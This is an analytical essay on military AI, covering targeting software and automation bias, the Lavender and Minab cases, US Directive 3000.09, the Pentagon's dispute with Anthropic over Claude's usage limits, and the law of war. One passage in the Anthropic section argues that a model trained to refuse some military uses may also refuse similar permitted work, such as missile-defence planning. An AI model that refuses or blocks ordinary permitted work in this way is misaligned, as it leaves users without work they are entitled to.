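Bondar and Mande then go beyond their own definition, saying the directive should cover any agent inside the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. This omits the condition about human intervention, on which their argument rests. Read literally, their proposal includes software whose every proposal a person checks, and perhaps a program that schedules ammunition deliveries.

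In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for treating decision-support software and autonomous weapons separately, because "military AI" covers many systems with different faults, and a criticism of one often fails to apply to another. Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Critics usually worry about how it frames a choice, how much its users trust it and how it affects a commander's judgement. With a drone that picks its own target, the worry is what happens when nobody is there to judge. The remedies differ too. Limiting a drone to a small area for ten minutes reduces its mistakes, but does not stop a staff officer from believing an out-of-date record. Hepworth and colleagues add that software that only shows commanders a shared picture of the battlefield doesn't make decisions, though it influences theirs.

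The narrower version of Bondar and Mande's proposal seems right and is compatible with this objection. Software and munitions together form an autonomous weapon once someone removes the approval step, wherever the software runs. While that step remains, calling the software autonomous would hide the fact officials most need to know, which is that a person still has to approve its choices. The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to an official's statement carried by NDTV, but revised US targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it.

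Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer who once had authority to launch Tomahawk missiles, calls Maven a weapons system for a more practical reason. She told Manson that soldiers who make lethal decisions through it should train as they would for a weapon, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Crews of older automated weapons spent weeks learning how their systems fail before they were allowed to operate them. Other targeting experts reject her label, but her point about training doesn't depend on it. The U.S. Army held a week of instruction for Maven trainers from 23 to 27 February 2026, ending the day before the war with Iran began. The official in charge of the training plan said the system was arriving so fast that courses had to catch up.

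### The time left for each decision

Three reviewers who work a 12-hour shift have 3 × 12 × 60 = 2,160 minutes between them. If the software sends them 300 proposals and one person looks at each, they have 7.2 minutes per proposal. If it sends 3,000, they have 43 seconds. These figures assume that nobody eats, rests or talks to a colleague, and that proposals arrive at an even pace. If two people must check every proposal, each has half as long.

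More proposals do more harm than the extra volume alone would suggest, because hurried people also catch fewer errors. Suppose 2% of proposals are wrong, and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors when they have seven minutes but only 30% when they have 43 seconds. (These three percentages are invented.)

| Proposals | Reviewers | Time for each | Wrong proposals | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
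|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 7.2 minutes | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 43 seconds | 60 | 30% | 42 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 7.2 minutes | 60 | 80% | 12 |

With the same three reviewers, ten times as many proposals lead to 35 times as many wrong approvals. Hiring 27 more people restores the original standard of review but cancels much of the reduction in staff that made the software attractive.

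These workloads are plausible. The "ultimate goal" for Maven is to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Not all of those decisions would be strikes, but if a cell of 20 people did nothing except review them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Reviewers can hurry through easy cases to save time for hard ones. A tank in an open field may need only a glance. But reviewers judge whether a target is easy or hard from its record, and that record may be wrong.

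### Lavender

The most disputed account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to rate people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks of the war a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army had tested a sample of several hundred names and found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

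If that error rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake, although the army did not attack everyone Lavender marked. At 20 seconds a name, three reviewers could review all 37,000 names in six 12-hour shifts each.

The Israeli army denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one, and said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The 20-second figure may also be wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later press reporting, it attributes the outcome to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

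No outsider has published logs that would settle this. The officers' account is detailed and comes from several people. The army's statement describes its rules, and reviewers could spend 20 seconds on a target even if those rules require an independent examination. Kahn and her co-authors may be right about the 20 seconds, but their explanation is hardly reassuring, because a commander who accepts a lower confidence score gets a longer list with more mistakes, which the reviewers still have to find.

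### Experiments on automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may not use it well. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It leads people to follow bad advice and to miss problems that triggered no alert. In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice even when the machine has a better record than they do.

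In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested people's tendencies to trust AI too much and to reject its advice. They studied 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew a lot. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described.

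If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave operators trusting the software more than they did before. But the participants were civilians answering a survey, with no lives at stake. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in because relatively junior personnel do this kind of identification.

Kahn and Horowitz later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin. Of the 529 cadets they invited at West Point, the US Army's academy, 236 did the same task in May 2025. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to over-trust the algorithm and better at judging when to rely on it.

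That is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that military training was the reason. The cadets were volunteers from one country, while the comparison group came from nine. They also took the test at least two years after the public did, and ordinary people got used to chatbots in that time. The cadets sat at a computer for about 12 minutes, without the fatigue and stress of the end of a night shift in wartime.

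*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which people judged whether images showed enemy combatants or civilians, then decided whether to kill. A robot, either physically present or on a screen, agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants gave in most of the time, even though its objections carried no information.

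Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and reverses six in ten of her answers when the robot objects (these figures are also invented). If the robot objects to 100 of her answers, she keeps 28 of the 70 correct ones and fixes 18 of the 30 mistakes. Her accuracy on those answers falls from 70% to 46%, even though she committed to each answer before the robot objected.

More reliable software can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 500 good proposals has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

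### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias killed people long before current AI systems existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Patriot's software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both failed, and the organisation habitually left the system on its automatic settings. The British defence ministry's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for a radar-hunting missile were very broad and that the crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. A Patriot crew sees an aircraft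 only as a symbol on a screen, so being "in the loop" does not help much if the symbol is wrong and the crew has no second source to check it against.

Too little trust in a machine can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. Reviewers therefore need some way of finding out when the machine is wrong, not just instructions to be suspicious of it.

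### AI in the war with Iran

The American campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest known test of this software in combat. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. People familiar with the planning told *The Washington Post* that Maven suggested and ranked targets and supplied their coordinates, and that AI tools also assessed the strikes afterwards. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" but said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

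By 11 March, twelve days into the war, Central Command had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. Mande and Allen call the pace of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That probably overstates the software's effect, since the number of aircraft and missiles available also limits the number of strikes. Officers had also chosen at least some of the first thousand targets before that first morning. The Israeli army says Israel and the United States spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites beforehand, and the United States had for decades been making plans and target lists for a war with Iran.

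The contribution of language models is less clear. Several people told the *Post* that Claude powered part of Maven and sped up the campaign. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how its software had helped select targets, according to Amnesty International USA. That is plausible, because the military runs the model on classified networks.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. Officials who took part in it described the findings anonymously to Bloomberg, and the fullest version of their account is in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).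 Most later articles repeat the same investigation, so they add little independent support.

The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the original mistake was that the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database. Targeting officials relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The age of the pictures can't be the whole explanation, because commercial images from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch.

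Staff then fed the uncorrected record into Maven along with other possible targets, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Work on such lists took several minutes instead of hours. The officials said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say where this expectation came from. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

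There were also fewer people to object, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90%. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site.

People had wrongly labelled the school as a base years before the war, and none of this shows that AI made that mistake. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also says the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Former military officials told Semafor that humans and outdated, human-curated data were to blame, and Air Force Times repeated their comments. A former senior defence official told the *Post* he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

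But if the investigators' account is accurate, the Maven software also contributed by helping to move a bad record from the database to the launch crews faster than anyone checked it, and some staff took the absence of an alert as reassurance. This is the second kind of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. No one knows whether a slower process would have saved the school. Analysts had failed to correct the entry for years, for reasons unrelated to AI, and Washington's demand for an overwhelming first day would have put pressure on any staff.

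A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has still not publicly accepted responsibility. Its report has been nearly complete for months, but officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon had not released it by early November. Until it does, claims about AI's share of the blame rest on the word of unnamed officials, some of whom may have reasons to prefer one explanation to another.

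### What makes review real

Enough time for review is the easiest condition to state and the first to be lost in a war. A commander who wants reviewers to spend seven minutes on each target has to limit the number of targets to what the reviewers can handle. If the commander sets the number of targets first, the reviewers have to divide their available time among them. More time would not necessarily have saved the school in Minab, because a reviewer who spent an hour rereading the same database entry would have found the same wrong label.

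Reviewers therefore also need information that did not come from the system they are checking. For a building, this could be a recent photograph, a public map or a call to an analyst who knows the town. Several targeting experts quoted by NDTV suggest automating some of these checks, such as by comparing each target with Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. After Minab, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already caught some. The function is a sensible addition, but it also gives staff a better reason to believe that an unflagged target is safe, and some of them already believed this in February, before they had good reason to.

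Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. In the American process, lawyers review proposed targets and a three-star commander usually approves them, so that authority formally exists. It is a weaker check if the people most likely to object are left out. Reviews by civilian-protection staff had become routine in recent years, but they were never mandatory, so planners could skip them.

An army can test whether reviewers properly check proposed targets by adding some it knows to be wrong and counting how many they reject. Airport security managers do much the same when they send dummy weapons through their scanners. An army can also publish how often reviewers reject a target and how long they take. Neither the United States nor Israel has released such figures for its targeting software.

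## National rules and company contracts

A person approves each strike when an army uses targeting software, but not when it uses an autonomous weapon. The most important approvals for autonomous weapons therefore come earlier, when officials decide whether to develop them and whether to give them to troops. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs those decisions.

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Its standard is "appropriate" human judgment, which a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service describes as flexible, with no single level that suits every situation. The directive is firmer in requiring testing and, for some weapons, approval by very senior officials.

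### From proposal to fielding

Suppose a company offers the US Army a small drone that circles over a stretch of road for 20 minutes and dives on the first armoured vehicle it recognises, without anyone approving the target. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a "senior review" of this drone. Three officials must approve it before formal development starts: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer.

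Before the Army can field the drone, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman have to approve it again. This time the third approval comes from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance.

The Army also has to test the drone in realistic conditions, against opponents who try to defeat it. The tests must give officials enough confidence that the drone will complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off or get further input from an operator. Jamming could block that input, so this drone would need to be able to break off on its own. The department's general counsel coordinates a separate review of whether the weapon is lawful.

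These approvals cover only what the officials reviewed. If the Army later wanted the drone to hunt supply trucks, or to search towns instead of open country, it would probably need both rounds of approval again. A system needs new approval when its targets, setting, mission or algorithms change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. An approval for "military vehicles" therefore leaves much more room for later changes than one for "tanks on open roads". The system must also be tested again after any change to how it operates, including changes from machine learning, according to the Congressional Research Service. That could be a heavy burden for drone makers who retrain their software every few weeks.

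### Exemptions and waivers

Small differences in design or purpose can remove the need for senior review.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has picked | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an extra mode in which it picks targets | Yes | The extra mode makes it autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends people against urgent or mass attacks |
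| The same gun set to fire at attacking soldiers | Yes | The exemption covers equipment, not people |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from incoming drones | No | It defends a deployed vehicle against equipment |
| Aircraft that finds and jams enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

Exempt weapons still go through the Pentagon's ordinary testing and buying procedures. The directive also calls for officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who decides whether a weapon needs review. Whoever decides has considerable power, because the three senior officials never review a weapon wrongly classed as exempt.

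The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Commanders will ask for waivers most often in wartime. A waiver removes the main check specific to autonomous weapons, but the law of war still applies.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposal had met the conditions, or officials had granted waivers. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon may have reviewed weapons since then.

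### What Congress has required

Congress has responded mainly by requiring information. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and to explain the reasons. The 2025 act added an annual report, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. The 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver.

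These laws make it harder to waive reviews without Congress knowing. But they don't limit what the Pentagon may approve, and the directive is only department policy. A defense secretary could rewrite it without a vote and tell Congress up to a month later.

Some newer proposals would speed up the use of autonomous weapons. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems, similar to the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth plans. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that the command would have its own budget line and authority over operational testing. Combining those powers could get prototypes into combat sooner, but it would also give the people who want a weapon more influence over whether it passes its tests. Only the Senate committee's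 version of the bill contains the provision.

### New doctrine and the order to rewrite the directive

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The document also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

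The directive already permitted supervised and fully autonomous weapons, so the doctrine did not legalise anything, but it suggests what planners expect to need. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That standard is stricter than the directive's, but it describes current practice, which officials could change without breaking any published rule.

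On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Annual reviews are easy to defend, because image recognition improved enormously in the more than ten years between the original directive and its first major revision. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also favours updating the definitions over rewriting them completely.

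The 90-day deadline drew more criticism. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, asked whether anyone had properly studied how a quick revision might endanger American troops. He worried about friendly fire and about losing access to bases. If an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might withdraw permission to use its airfields or airspace. An adversary could exploit this by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This is a good argument because it does not depend on any moral objection to autonomous weapons and applies equally to a commander who wants as many of them as possible.

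The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No revised directive appears to be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists several tasks due by January 2027, and a new directive is not among them. This is weak evidence that the old version is still in force. The Pentagon could have issued a new one quietly, as it did with the April doctrine, which reporters did not uncover until June. If it did, the defence committees should have received notice within 30 days, but they did not have to tell the public.

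### The two uses Anthropic refused

Also in 2026, the Pentagon tried to stop its AI suppliers from setting limits of their own. Its largest dispute was with Anthropic, which develops Claude and had a $200 million Pentagon contract. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

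The department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on using Claude in lethal autonomous warfare and for the mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

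In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until the 27th to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relies on the appeals court's opinion.

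The government went far beyond ending the contract. On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier as a security threat. They also ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists these measures and calls the record the government submitted to justify them "slim".

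The war with Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was reportedly still running inside Maven. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic told the courts that the department was contradicting itself by wanting to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it. The department could reply that replacing software during a war takes time, even if the software is a risk.

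### Who should decide what is allowed

The department's best argument is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. Congress can change the law and voters can remove a president, but neither can remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda, makes the practical case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), writing that a vital AI supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

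That uncertainty could be a problem with a language model, because training it to refuse one kind of request can make it refuse others that look similar. A staff officer planning missile defence, where supervised automatic fire has been normal for decades, might find that the model refuses to help. If the model was already part of a larger system, people might not discover this until the system was in use.

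Anthropic's case begins with its claim that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, which the court sets out at the start of the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* from March. The developer of a model has usually tested it more than anyone else, and selling it for a use in which the developer expects it to fail would be reckless. Anthropic had also been open about its limits, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

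A contract that allows any "lawful" use also restricts autonomous weapons less than the wording suggests. US policy allows weapons with no human in the loop, and the department can waive the senior review or rewrite the directive, so a company that agrees to such a contract accepts both the current rules and any later changes to them. The law of war still applies, but governments disagree about what it requires of these weapons.

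In principle, the department has the better argument about who should set the rules. Limits on weapons should be the same whichever company wins a contract. But this argument would be stronger if Congress had set some limits itself. It also supports buying from another supplier more clearly than penalising a company that refuses.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures that month with a preliminary injunction. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion while it heard the case. It did not want judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

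On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In her view, the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

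On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. The court's case involved the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva, she argued that a supplier does not become this kind of risk by openly and honestly enforcing its own limits.

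Anthropic objects that the majority's reading could apply to every government contractor. The objection has some force, since a truck maker that fits a speed limiter also controls how its product operates. But the act also required the secretary to find that excluding Claude was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Those findings would be hard to make against the truck maker, although courts tend to defer to the executive on national security.

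The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin saw its action as punishment for speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the exclusion happened because Anthropic refused a contract term and had no connection with the company's public advocacy. The majority accepted that the department had skipped procedures the act requires before an exclusion, but called the error harmless. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that both cases rest on the same facts and record.

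For now, Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader designation, but the department can still exclude Claude from its own systems and contracts under the 2018 act. Contractors have to remove it only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet.

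The court is unlikely to settle whether AI like Claude belongs in autonomous weapons, because the litigation concerns procurement law, fair procedure and free speech.

### Terms other suppliers accepted

Other AI companies accepted the lawful-use standard, some with conditions. Their contracts are mostly secret, so a comparison has to rely on company statements and press reports.

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within about a day of the ban on Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the department may use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction may prohibit very little, because the department's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. It may therefore fall short of what Anthropic wanted, although it sounds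 similar.

OpenAI has replied to this kind of criticism that its contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a looser directive would not loosen the contract. If so, the 2023 text will still matter for OpenAI's models after a new one replaces it. The company also says that its models run only in the cloud, not on weapons. That would keep them off a drone that has to work without a radio link. But software in a data centre can still choose targets and send the coordinates to a simple drone, an arrangement that Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover.

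Press reports in February said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the lawful-use standard for classified systems. In April, reports described a similar agreement with Google. Under the reported terms, the AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google cannot veto lawful operations. Google seems to have accepted a statement of intent rather than the enforceable limit Anthropic wanted.

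Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers' choices and filed a brief in their personal capacity supporting Anthropic. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed another.

### Policies in five other countries

The United States is unusual in publishing the names of the offices that must approve an autonomous weapon. Most other governments state general principles and leave the procedure vague.

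Britain comes closest to the American approach. Since 2022 its defence ministry has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon live or setting its limits before launch, so Britain does not require a human in the loop either.

China proposes to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In a 2022 paper, it described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. A weapon with a working off switch would not meet that description, so China can support a ban without giving up much, as it could under its narrow 2018 definition.

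Russia says that existing law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep its weapons under human control. Israel also opposes new treaty rules and argues that commanders can exercise human judgment when they plan an attack and set a weapon's limits. Neither has published a detailed approval procedure comparable to the American one, so it is hard to tell what their officials would refuse to approve.

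Ukraine reportedly bans drones that target people fully autonomously in the final stage. The ban is more specific than any of these policies, though Ukrainian officials have discussed relaxing it.

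## The law of war, moral responsibility and the treaty talks

A contract that permits "all lawful uses" permits only what the law permits. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the general rules on attacks apply. Under the three main rules, as Anews summarises them, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants (distinction), avoid disproportionate harm to civilians (proportionality) and take feasible precautions to protect them (precautions). Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out these rules most fully. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept versions of the three rules as customary law, which binds every state.

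### Six hours over a valley

Suppose a commander learns that enemy tanks are moving through a valley ten kilometres long, with a village at one end and a main road beside the river. Jamming would cut any radio link. She therefore launches a loitering munition that will destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in the valley between 6 a.m. and noon. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Under the rule of distinction, she may attack only combatants, civilians who are taking part in the fighting, and military objects. An enemy tank is a military object almost wherever it stands, so she can make much of this judgment before launch. She can also find out whether enemy medics use armoured ambulances, whether peacekeepers patrol the valley and whether her own side's vehicles will enter it. But at 6 a.m. she cannot know what will be under the drone at 11.40. It might be an ambulance with mud over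 its red cross, or a tank whose crew have climbed out and raised their hands. A crew that is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, although the tank still is.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm a commander expects would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" she anticipates. Additional Protocol I gives no formula for weighing tanks against lives, and her decision is judged by what she could reasonably expect at the time, regardless of the outcome. Before launch, she can estimate how much destroying a tank would help in the current battle, and she can choose a small warhead. But she can't know who will be near the tank when the weapon strikes, or whether destroying it will still matter. A tank that is leading an attack at seven may have broken down by eleven, and the rest of its unit may have surrendered.

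Judging proportionality only at launch can also permit a strike that a pilot would have to abandon. Suppose the drone is equally likely to find its tank in any of ten places. In nine of them the blast would kill no civilians, but the tenth is beside the village market, where it would kill eight. At launch the expected toll is (9 × 0 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 0.8 deaths, which the commander might accept to destroy the tank. A pilot who saw the tank beside the market would expect eight deaths and might have to turn away. Lawyers disagree about whether "the attack" is the launch or the final dive. If it is the dive, the commander has to exclude the market from the search area before launch, because nobody can make that decision afterwards.

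The rule on precautions requires her to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and to warn civilians if circumstances permit. She does most of this before launch. She can exclude the village and the road, send a reconnaissance drone first, and replace the six-hour flight with three two-hour flights, checking the valley again before each one.

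The rule also requires the commander to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Once the drone has no link, she can't learn of either. A government could argue that the duty to cancel never arises if she learns nothing, and that jamming makes a link unfeasible. The stronger argument seems to be that a commander shouldn't be able to escape a duty by choosing a weapon that keeps her ignorant.

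| Rule | What the commander can judge before launch | What she cannot know until the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether enemy tanks are in the valley, and who else drives armoured vehicles there | Whether this vehicle is an ambulance, or its crew is surrendering |
| Proportionality | The likely value of a destroyed tank, the size of the warhead, where civilians usually are | Who is near the vehicle, and whether destroying it still matters |
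| Precautions | The weapon, the area, the hours, any warning and the last reconnaissance | Whether a new fact means the attack should stop |

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that the rules on attacks bind people and not weapons, which leaves the judgments in the last column to the commander. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on these weapons, leans toward requiring the drone itself to make them. It says that an army could not use a machine unless the machine understood context and could tell combatants from civilians. The manual seems right, since no one expects a rifle to make that distinction. But its view makes the commander's task harder, because before launch she has to foresee well enough what the drone will do in every situation it is likely to meet.

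She probably can't foresee enough over six hours with the village and the road inside the search area, but she probably can if she limits the search to 20 minutes and to the open fields where scouts have just seen tanks.

### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known moral objection to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He assumes that fighting justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, and he considers three candidates. The programmers did not choose the target, and they may have warned the army that the machine could go wrong. The commander could not predict the weapon's choice of target, so blaming her would be unfair. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. He compares it to sending child soldiers into battle, because they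 act too independently for their officers to control but understand too little to be blamed.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for what they deploy. *Warfare* says that a person still chose to use the weapon, and that this person may be a better candidate for blame than the tool. Sparrow was mainly thinking of machines that learn and act for their own reasons, and nobody has built a weapon with that kind of moral agency. The commander in the valley knows what kind of target her drone will look for, and where and when it will search. If tests had shown her that two-thirds of the objects it would attack were not targets, as in the earlier calculation for a wide search area, launching it would be reckless and it would be fair to blame her for the result.

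Criminal law makes it harder to hold someone responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. Most crimes require a guilty mind, which a machine does not have, so prosecutors would have to prove that the commander intended the harm or knowingly took an unjustified risk. A careful commander whose drone malfunctions would not be guilty, just as a careful pilot isn't guilty when a guided bomb fails and hits a house. Few people think the pilot's innocence makes guided bombs immoral. A state can also owe compensation for violations by its armed forces even if no court convicts anyone.

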